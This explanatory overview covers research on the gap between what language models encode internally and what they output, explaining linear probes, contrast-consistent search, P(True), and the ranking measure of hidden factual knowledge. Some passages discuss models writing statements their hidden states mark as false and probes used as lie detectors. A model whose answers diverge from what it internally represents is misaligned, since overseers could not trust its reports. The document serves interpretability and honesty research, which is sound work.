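# The gap between what language models know internally and what they say, and how it changes with scale

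## Knowing and saying in a language model

The knowing-saying gap is the difference between how well a classifier can read a correct answer from a language model's internal activity and how often the model gives that answer. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it computes many intermediate numbers to make each prediction. Researchers can record those numbers in any model whose files are public. In many cases, they have found that a simple classifier recovers the right answer from the numbers while the model writes a wrong one. Researchers disagree about how large the gap is and whether it widens or narrows as models get bigger. Both questions matter to anyone who judges a model by its outputs. They also matter for AI safety, because some argue that a gap that widens with size would show that a model's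 internal values constrain its behavior only loosely.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct thirty times which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. The model, an open one with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", which is correct, once. The researchers had also trained a classifier to judge from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right. From the thirty answers, the classifier picked Blaenavon.

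That example is a favorable one, taken from a list of cases where the classifier succeeded. Across all the trivia questions like it, where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the classifier picked the right answer 53 percent of the time, while the model's ordinary answer was right 11 percent of the time. Over the whole trivia test, the figures were 71 and 63 percent. The classifier could only choose among answers the model had written, so it could not help on questions where all thirty were wrong.

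### From hidden state to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every list, based partly on the tokens that came before. The list at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt matters most for an answer because the model produces its next token from that state alone (Ding and Zhang, 2026, *Causal Tongue-Tie*).

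The last step, the readout, uses the final hidden state to compute a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy choice then takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. In sampling, a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. The thirty answers about Wales came from sampling, and the "ordinary answer" in the percentages above came from greedy choice.

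A model's answer to a yes-or-no question depends on one number, the logit margin, which is the score for YES minus the score for NO. If the model must choose greedily between the two, it answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, whether the margin is 0.1 or 8. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) treats the path from final hidden state to margin to answer as a chain in which each step can lose information about the truth but cannot add any. A model can therefore give the same wrong answer for different reasons. The hidden state may contain no information about the right answer, the step from hidden state to margin may lose that information, or the margin may reflect the information but still have the wrong sign.

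Language models first learn to predict huge quantities of text. Post-training then teaches them to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders approve of. Villuri and colleagues note that this stage does not directly supervise the hidden states, which users never see. They conjecture that it could therefore make a model's answers diverge from its internal computation. Post-training does change the output scores, however. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) compared models from the AI company Anthropic before and after post-training. Afterwards, the models' probabilities no longer matched how often they were right, though a single temperature adjustment largely corrected the mismatch.

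### The linear probe

The usual classifier in this research is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b a constant, and p the probe's estimate of how likely it is that, for instance, an answer is correct. To train the probe, researchers collect hidden states from examples with known labels and adjust w and b, but not the language model, until p is high for correct answers and low for wrong ones. They then test the probe on examples that were not used in training.

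Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) explain in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* why the probe is a simple weighted sum. A more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy by learning a complicated boundary, whereas a weighted sum succeeds only if the hidden states of the two groups already lie on different sides of a flat boundary. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it.

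Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on where one draws the line between yes and no. Suppose a probe gives two correct answers scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and two wrong answers scores of 0.7 and 0.6. Its AUROC is 1.0, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it labels all four answers correct, so its accuracy is 50 percent. Subtracting the accuracy of a model's outputs from a probe's AUROC would therefore mix two different quantities.

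### Four things called "knowing"

Papers on the gap use the word "know" for at least four abilities, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The most direct test of what a model knows is whether it ranks the right answer first. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of knowledge on this test, measuring how often a score drawn from the model places a correct answer above a plausible wrong one. The score can come from hidden states or from outputs, so the paper can compare the two using the same measure.

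A model may also carry a signal that its own answer is wrong, which requires much less than knowing the right answer. Orgad and colleagues trained their probe to tell correct answers from wrong ones, then used it to choose among thirty candidates. An error signal can also be accurate but predict little about the final answer. Goel and colleagues planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic and trained probes to detect them. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model setups, but were close to chance at predicting whether the planted error would lead to a wrong final answer.

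Recognition is the ability to pick out the right answer when it is shown. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, shows a model a question with its candidate answers and reads from the hidden states which candidate the model recognizes as correct. Across eight models, the method's balanced accuracy was 70 to 87 percent, compared with 25 percent for chance and 28 to 40 percent on questions whose answers the models did not know. Models can also recognize answers that they fail to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, gives the example of the British band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly say where Oasis first played, yet fail to answer when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Nearly all of the 13 models in the study did worse on such reversed questions than on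 direct ones when they had to produce the answer themselves. When given answer options, they did about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, or better.

Calderon and colleagues use "encoding" for the remaining ability, completing a fact in a familiar context. They give the model a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the fact, and ask it either to continue the text or to answer a question placed at the end. If more than half of its gradable responses to either task are correct, the fact counts as encoded. To count as known, a fact must meet the same threshold on all four separate questions, which cover both directions and two phrasings. Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge therefore comes from the definitions, since encoding requires success on only one task and knowledge requires success on every question.

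### Asking the model whether it is right

There is a way to look for a sense of error without opening the model up. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a score named P(True). They show the model a question and a proposed answer, often one it has just written, and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. What they record is the probability the model gives to "True" at that point, whichever option it would go on to write. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compute it from the two options alone:

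P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If a model puts a probability of 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B, with the rest scattered over other tokens, P(True) is 0.75.

P(True) comes from the readout, so it belongs on the output side of any comparison, even though it never appears in the model's text. If a probe beats a model's greedy answer but not its P(True), a well-chosen question would have revealed everything the probe found. On Mistral-7B-Instruct's trivia answers, Orgad and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for P(True), both measured at the tokens that carry the answer. Some of the difference may be because the probe was trained on labeled examples, while P(True) used none.

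P(True) improved with model size on almost every task in Kadavath and colleagues' series, which ran from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Kapikiran and colleagues later tested five recent models and found no systematic dependence on size. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones better in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (AUROC 0.71) than in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3-3B (0.57). On MMLU's exam questions, Ministral had the higher AUROC, 0.67 to GPT-4.1's 0.62, although it answered only 35 percent of them correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 56 percent. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) likewise reports improvement with size within one family of models and no simple relation across families.

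The older result isolates the effect of size better, because Kadavath and colleagues' models shared an architecture and a training setup, while the newer studies compare models whose training also differed. But Kadavath and colleagues also found that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a small model had written them, so a small model grading its own answers has an easier task than a large model grading its own.

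### The arithmetic of the gap

Ding and Zhang define the gap as a subtraction:

gap = probe accuracy − output accuracy

The probe and the model's output are compared on the same questions. One question is about the effect of smoking in an imaginary world where it prevents lung cancer. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, outputs "No", which matches common sense, while the probe gives "Yes", which matches the prompt. Over a set of such questions, the probe was right about 97 percent of the time and the output about 50 percent, a gap of nearly 50 percentage points. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would also be right roughly 50 percent of the time.

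The gap between what a model knows and what it says depends heavily on the kind of question. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) gave the same Qwen model several multiple-choice tests and trained a probe to identify the correct option in each. On TruthfulQA, the model chose correctly 58.8 percent of the time and the probe scored 21.3 points higher. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, the model scored 65.2 percent and the probe scored only 0.2 points higher. Gaps at different model sizes are therefore comparable only if the questions stay the same.

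It follows from the subtraction that the gap widens with scale only if probe accuracy rises faster than output accuracy. A better probe score in a bigger model does not show this, nor does a wrong answer from a very capable one. Take two invented models from one family, tested on the same questions:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 30% | 75% |
| Output accuracy | 20% | 60% |
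| Gap in percentage points | 10 | 15 |
| Gap relative to output accuracy | 50% | 25% |
| Gap relative to the output's errors | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Probe accuracy rose from 30 to 75 percent and output accuracy from 20 to 60 percent, so the gap widened from 10 to 15 points. Relative to output accuracy, the gap halved, from 10/20 to 15/60. Gekhman and colleagues use a similar ratio when they report an average relative gap of 40 percent. As a share of the model's errors, which measures how much of its failure the gap accounts for, the gap tripled, from 10/80 to 15/40. All three figures are correct, so a claim that the gap grows or shrinks should state which measure it uses. It should also give the starting level, since a probe that already scores near 100 percent on the small model has little room to rise.

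Researchers disagree about what the gap is and how it changes with scale. Orgad and colleagues, like Gekhman and colleagues, hold that models contain answers they do not give. Villuri and colleagues think probes overstate this hidden knowledge, because most of it is already present in the model's output scores. Some researchers think scale closes the gap, but the best support so far is partial. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of what open models know about mythology, found that the gap shrank with size in all five model families it compared but closed in none. Others think scale leaves the gap open or widens it. Ding and Zhang found that it was still near 50 points in a Qwen model more than a hundred times the size of the smallest they tested, and Calderon and colleagues argue that scale improves what models store more than what they can recall.

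## Truth and error signals in models that answer wrongly

One early reason to look for truth inside language models was that their training can lead them to give false answers. A model trained to imitate human text also learns human mistakes, and a model trained to please human raters may make errors that the raters cannot spot. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, expected that making models bigger would not fix this by itself, because the problem comes from what the training rewards. They looked for a way to answer questions from a model's hidden states without using its outputs or human labels.

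### A truth direction without labels

Burns and colleagues replaced the labels that an ordinary probe learns from with a rule of logic, which is that the answer to a clear yes-or-no question cannot be both yes and no. In their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, they first write out each question twice, once with each answer, to form a contrast pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They then run the model on both texts and record a hidden state for each.

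These two hidden states differ mainly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's hidden state, then do the same for the "No" texts. The difference in truth remains, because "Yes" is right for some questions and "No" for others.

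A linear probe then turns each adjusted hidden state into a probability that the text is true. Call it p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the questions, as small as possible:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every text, so the confidence loss penalizes any pair in which neither probability is close to zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the consistency loss is zero but the confidence loss is 0.25.

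For a new question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and answers yes if the result is above 0.5. Neither loss determines which side is "true", so a probe that gets every answer backwards can do just as well in training. Burns and colleagues tried both labelings on each test set and reported the better one, so their scores used a little information about the right answers.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the label-free method was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own outputs were right 67.2 percent of the time, after a correction that made the models choose each answer equally often, so the method's advantage was a modest four points. A probe trained with labels on the same hidden states reached 83.7 percent, which suggests that the hidden states contained much more information about the right answers than the label-free method could find.

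The researchers also tried to make the models answer wrongly by placing several incorrectly answered questions before each real one. Most models were unaffected. In UnifiedQA, a model built for answering questions, the accuracy of the outputs fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the label-free probe's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The probe held up on the part of UnifiedQA that reads the question, but on the part that writes the answer its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, much as the outputs' did, so some of the information present after the model read the question was lost before it answered.

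This is good evidence of a gap but weaker evidence that the model was imitating falsehoods while knowing the truth. Burns and colleagues noticed that a series of *correctly* answered questions had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. Critics have also objected that the method finds the most prominent difference left after the subtraction, which need not be truth (*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, 2024).

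### Why a model writes what it would judge false

A model can write a false sentence while carrying an internal sign that it is false, without anything like an intention to deceive. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives three reasons this can happen. First, a model commits to each token as it writes. After "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, and GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong. Second, the probability of a true answer may be split among many phrasings, leaving a single false phrasing as the most likely. Third, sampling can pick an unlikely word that makes the sentence false.

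Azaria and Mitchell also explain why a model would have an internal sign of whether a statement is true. After the sentence "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is more likely to say that people once believed this, so a model predicts better if it represents the sentence as false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced the effect in a one-layer network trained on text that groups true statements with true ones and false with false. The network memorized individual facts within a few steps. Much later, it learned to separate true statements from false ones with a linear boundary, and its predictions improved.

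To test for such a signal in a real model, Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. They trained a small neural network on the model's hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth. With OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta, accuracy at the best layer averaged 71 percent, ranging from 61 percent on animals to 81 percent on cities. The same kind of classifier reached only 54 percent using representations from BERT, an older language model, so the wording of the statements was not enough to identify the true ones.

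Even with worked examples in the prompt, OPT's own true-or-false judgments were right about 54 percent of the time, 17 points below the classifiers, on a test where guessing would score 50 percent. Part of that gap reflects OPT's trouble with the format of the question, since it could hardly do the task without examples. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found the classifiers failed on statements containing the word "not".

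*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reported a much larger difference, 40 percentage points, between probe accuracy and generation accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The model was LLaMA-7B, another Meta model. The probes read attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, and the probe on the best head separated true answers from false ones with 83.3 percent accuracy.

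However, the two accuracies come from different tasks. The probe labels a finished answer as true or false, so guessing gets about half right, while the model has to write a true answer itself. The 40-point gap therefore does not mean that LLaMA held the right answer to an extra 40 percent of the questions.

Li and colleagues' second experiment gives more evidence on whether the signal affects what the model writes. For each of 48 heads, they computed the direction from its average activity on false answers to its average activity on true ones, then pushed the head's activity in that direction at every token. The share of truthful answers rose from 31.6 to 49.1 percent. In a separate comparison, pushing in a random direction changed almost nothing. But putting a few example answers in the prompt, with no intervention, raised the share to 49.5 percent, so ordinary prompting worked about as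 well. Stronger pushes also made the model reply "I have no comment" more often, which counts as truthful but gives the user no information.

### The token that carries the answer

Most of these early probes use the hidden state at the last token of a statement or answer, and others use the last token of the question. Both are poor places to look for an error in a long reply. The hidden state at the end of the question is computed before the model has written anything, so it is the same whichever answer the model goes on to give. The end of a reply may be many words past the part that makes the answer right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...".

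Orgad and colleagues define exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the reply is correct. They used an instruction-following model to find these tokens and trained linear probes at every layer and at many positions. The error signal was strong just after the question and faded as the model wrote. It peaked at the exact answer and rose again, less sharply, toward the end.

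The scores below are AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones in two post-trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. WinoBias tests whether a model works out whom a pronoun refers to when gender stereotypes suggest the wrong person. The last column gives the best of several scores that use only outputs, including P(True) and the answer's token scores.

| Model and test | Probe at last token | Probe at exact answer | Best output score |
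|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trivia | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mistral, WinoBias | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Mistral, math | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3, trivia | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3, WinoBias | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3, math | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

These results are among the best evidence that hidden states carry error information that outputs lack. The probe performs best in every comparison at the exact answer, and on WinoBias it is nearly perfect while the output scores are little better than chance. But its advantage varies widely. For Llama 3 it is only 0.04 on trivia and 0.06 on math, where the scores of the answer tokens already reveal most errors.

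The probes were trained on labeled examples from the same dataset they were tested on, so they might have learned patterns specific to that dataset rather than a general sign of error. Orgad and colleagues therefore trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most scored above 0.5, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that models have one universal representation of truth. But most of this advantage vanished when Orgad and colleagues subtracted the best output score's result on each dataset.

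Probes did generalize between tasks that require similar skills, such as different kinds of factual recall or different tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model has several separate signals, each tied to a skill. If so, a developer cannot train one probe on trivia and trust it to catch errors in a model's legal reasoning or arithmetic.

### Sensing an error without holding the answer

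In the Welsh example, the probe could pick "Blaenavon" only because it was among the model's thirty answers. Otherwise the probe might have flagged all thirty as wrong without indicating the right answer.

Orgad and colleagues grouped trivia questions by the pattern of the model's thirty answers to each one. For some questions, the model gave the right answer at least half the time, and for others it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. For the rest, it gave a right and a wrong answer at similar rates, or gave more than ten different answers. Using a probe to choose among the answers helped little where the model was already mostly right. It raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some of the groups where the model mostly repeated one mistake, alternated between two answers or gave many different ones. They suggest that in such cases a tendency to produce likely text may override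 a tendency to answer truthfully.

A second set of probes tried to predict the pattern from the hidden states of a single answer. Across four models, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for spotting questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Guessing was therefore much easier to detect from hidden states than a repeated wrong answer. This is compatible with *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a firmly learned mistake would look much like a firmly learned fact in the hidden states.

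An error signal can even appear before there is an answer to judge. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question and then let the model answer. They averaged the hidden states of the questions it got right, averaged those of the questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, w. A new question's score is its position along that direction:

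score = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here h is the question's hidden state, μ the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ the length of w. The direction came from trivia questions and was tested on other subjects in six models. It predicted success fairly well on which country a city is in (AUROC 0.73 to 0.88) and on simple sums (0.78 to 0.86), but was at or near chance (0.50 to 0.60) on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Directions found for each dataset predicted success reasonably well on that dataset, which again suggests separate signals for separate skills.

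Such a score predicts whether the model will answer correctly, but need not contain the answer. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" scored low, so the researchers suggest that the direction measures confidence. It also partly reflects how difficult the question is. On trivia, a classifier that saw only the question's text, not the model's hidden states, beat the direction in five of the six models. The hidden states were more useful on the other subjects, where the text-only classifier usually did worse than the direction.

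Forecasting is a more recent and more demanding test, because many models now state how likely their answers are to be right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. A probe ranked right forecasts above wrong ones about as well as the model's stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better only in calibration. Its confidence differed from accuracy by 4.4 points on average, compared with 9.3 for the model's stated confidence. For example, when the model stated 93 percent confidence, it was right 70 percent of the time.

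For this model, the probe corrected exaggerated confidence but found no extra information about which forecasts were wrong. In GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, the probe did rank forecasts better than stated confidence did. Its AUROC was 0.11 higher, even after the researchers removed cases in which the model's thinking had already given a probability. In a related model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

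The probe also detected influences that the model's thinking left out. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the prompt of Eternis-Forecaster 8B. In 23 percent of the cases where this moved the stated probability by more than five points, the thinking changed no more than it would have by chance. In those cases, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the probability 78.5 percent of the time. The article's effect was therefore visible in the model's final number, but the output didn't explain it.

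Results from a larger model in the same series, with 32 billion parameters, show that an error signal may carry little information about the right answer. Sarfati and colleagues made the model answer immediately, without thinking, and recorded its most probable candidate answers. When its first choice was wrong, the right answer was usually not among the candidates, and thinking corrected only 4 percent of the wrong choices. They call these confident errors "genuine ignorance". Because they read the candidates from output probabilities, a probe might conceivably have found more. But a model can also have good reason to doubt its answer to a question about the future without any way of knowing the right one.

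### Whether the signal grows with size

Marks and Tegmark offer the clearest early evidence that bigger models represent truth better. They compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the 7B model, hidden states for the number statements grouped by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", so a probe trained on one would get the other backwards. In the 70B model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along a common direction.

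Probes therefore transferred to new subjects better in the two larger models. There, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95 percent accuracy. Marks and Tegmark also ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that the probes detect likely text. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, yet "France" is the most probable ending. On some sets of statements like this, probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying which were true.

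They then tested whether the models use the direction by adding it to the hidden states at the end of a false statement and measuring how far the output moved toward "TRUE". On their scale, 0 is no effect and 1 is the full confidence the model gives to real truths. A direction computed from the difference between averages had an effect of 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.81 in the 70-billion one. A direction from an ordinary trained probe had effects of 0.33 and 0.61. The signal affects the output in both models, but its measured effect was larger in the bigger model only when the direction came from the trained probe.

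Marks and Tegmark chose statements that the models very likely understood, so their results concern how general the signal is but don't measure how often a model contradicts it. They tested only one family of models and cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues likewise report that their signal was strongest and most consistent in the largest model they tested, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. On questions about Olympic medals, this model had clearly the highest AUROC, at 0.77 compared with 0.68 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. On the birth years of notable people, however, it scored 0.71, below four of the other five models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama at 0.72. They tested only one model with 70 billion parameters, so the evidence that the signal strengthens with scale is weak.

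The gap between what a model knows and what it says can be smaller in a model with a stronger internal signal, as it was in the larger of the same two Llama models. On all six question sets, the probe's advantage over stated confidence was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion one. The larger model's stated confidence was also much more informative than the smaller one's, and on simple sums it scored higher than the probe, 0.91 to 0.84. Size may not be the cause, since the larger model had been trained to follow instructions and the smaller one apparently had not.

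Training alone can produce the same pattern. Sarfati and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on competition math against a version of it trained to answer correctly and report its confidence accurately. The probe's AUROC was 0.89 in the original model and 0.93 in the trained version. The best output-based score rose more, from 0.75 to 0.87, which cut the probe's advantage by more than half.

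## Hidden factual knowledge

An error signal does not show that a model holds the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues designed a stricter test, which counts knowledge as hidden only if a score taken from the hidden states ranks answers better than any score taken from the outputs. All three models in their study met this standard as far as they could test it, but the largest gap between hidden-state and output scores was about four times the smallest.

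### Knowledge as a ranking

For a single question, list the correct answers, counting wordings such as "NYC" and "New York City" separately. Then list plausible wrong answers of the same type, such as other cities, and pair every correct answer with every wrong one. K is the share of these pairs that a given score ranks the right way:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct-wrong pairs)

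A tie counts as zero. The full definition also averages K over different phrasings of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 when K equals 1 and 0 otherwise, so the average of K* over many questions is the share of facts for which the score ranks the answers perfectly.

A model has no single K, because the result depends on which score does the ranking. Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to output tokens, and internal if it can also use what the model computes along the way, such as hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, for some internal score,

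average K (internal score) > highest average K (any external score) + Δ

where Δ is a margin large enough to rule out chance differences. One good internal score is enough, but it has to beat every possible external one. A weak probe can therefore only make hidden knowledge look smaller than it is, whereas leaving out a good external score can make it look larger.

The study used three external scores. The simplest is the probability that the model would write the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The second adjusts that product for length, so that long answers don't score lower merely because they have more tokens. The third is P(True), the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being correct.

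### The maker of the Volvo B58

One test question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives the scores of six candidate answers from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters.

| Candidate | Probability | Length-adjusted probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
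| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By plain probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks last. This puts three pairs in the right order, so K is 3/8. After the length adjustment, "BMW Group" also scores slightly higher than "Volvo", which leaves two pairs in the right order and lowers K to 2/8.

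P(True) does better, with a K of 5/8. It ranks "Volvo Buses" above three of the four wrong answers and "Volvo" above two. "Volvo Buses" ties with the fourth, "BMW Group", at 0.980, and the tie doesn't count. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K and K* are both 1.

The probe scores all six candidates below 0.5, so it succeeds only in how it ranks them. Part of that ranking is fragile, since "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group". K measures only which answer scores higher, not the size of the gap.

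The gap also depends on the choice of candidate answers. If the list had contained only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four scores would have ranked the correct answer first and there would have been no gap. Gekhman and colleagues therefore took the wrong answers from the model's own outputs, which include plausible mistakes such as "BMW".

### Why rank the answers to one question

Earlier studies mostly tested probes on single answers drawn from many different questions. A score can do well on that task even if it only reflects how easy each question is. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and is right nine times, then answers a hard question ten times and is right once. A score that gives 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.1 to every answer to the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty answers. But it gives right and wrong answers to the same question equal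 scores, so its K is 0 for both questions.

Models also tend to get the same questions wrong, so a probe can predict one model's errors from another model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) separates this shared difficulty from model-specific information by considering only questions on which models disagree. On these, probes on a model's own hidden states outperformed probes on another model's by about 5 percent for factual questions and had no advantage in mathematics.

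Ranking candidate answers to the same question prevents the score from using the question's difficulty as a shortcut. K reaches 1 only if the score places the correct answers above every wrong candidate, which takes more than doubt about a wrong answer. This makes K better evidence that the model holds the fact, although the sampled candidates can still omit a wrong answer that would have scored higher than the correct one.

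### How the study worked

Besides Gemma, Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using post-trained versions of all three. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata, and asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. Each of these relations has many possible answers, but usually only one is correct. The researchers excluded capitals, which are easier to guess, and locations, where a city and a country might both be acceptable. That left about 1,700 test questions per model.

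For each question, a model gave its greedy answer and then 1,000 more at temperature 1. For the 64 percent of questions where none of these matched the dataset's answer word for word, the researchers added that answer to the list. They dropped the roughly 8 percent of questions where every sampled answer was right, because there were no wrong answers to rank. Counting these questions as perfect for every score would have made the relative gaps slightly smaller.

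A larger model from another family, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, compared each candidate with the dataset's answer. It followed a short series of checks, such as whether both names refer to a person and whether it is the same person. The researchers labeled 1,080 of its decisions by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99 percent. High accuracy was easier to reach because wrong candidates outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1. A more useful measure is the share of accepted answers that were correct, which was between 91 and 100 percent, depending on the relation. Simple text matching would have found only 19 to 40 percent of the correct answers.

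The internal score came from a linear probe that read the model's hidden state for a question paired with a candidate answer. A probe trained on a model's own answers may learn to recognize familiar questions instead of correct answers, because the right answers come mostly from familiar questions and the wrong ones from unfamiliar ones.

To avoid this, the researchers trained the probe mainly on facts the model appeared to know. They kept 2,000 training questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding and used those answers as the positive examples. For each negative example, they sampled answers to the same question at temperature 2 until one was wrong. None of the test questions appeared in the probe's training data.

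### A gap in every comparison

In all twelve comparisons (three models on four relations), the probe had a higher average K than the best external score, and the difference was statistically significant. The same was true of K*. The relative gap in K averaged 40 percent, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. It was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama, which implies about 50 percent for Mistral.

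P(True) was the best external score in all twelve. It was also why Llama's gap was small, since the probe's lead over the two probability scores was much larger. Llama can therefore recognize much of what it fails to write, if someone proposes the answer and asks whether it is right.

The three models are close in size, so size cannot explain why the gap was four times as large in Gemma as in Llama. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that differences in training data, training methods or architecture may be responsible, but did not test these explanations. Variation this large among models of similar size makes it hard to find a trend with scale by comparing models from different families.

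### Ranked first but never written

For 56 percent of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, but the model seemed to know some of the correct answers. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list for these questions, the probe sometimes ranked it above every wrong candidate. They report that such cases made up 9 percent of all questions.

A second count, which gives 7.2 percent, requires that the model never wrote a correct answer, that the probe ranked the answers perfectly, and that the model gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1 percent. The last condition is meant to exclude answers that the model missed by chance. But an answer with a probability of 1 percent would be missing from 1,000 independent draws only about four times in 100,000. Such misses are far too rare to explain the drop from 9 to 7.2 percent, so most of it must come from some other detail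 of the sampling or counting.

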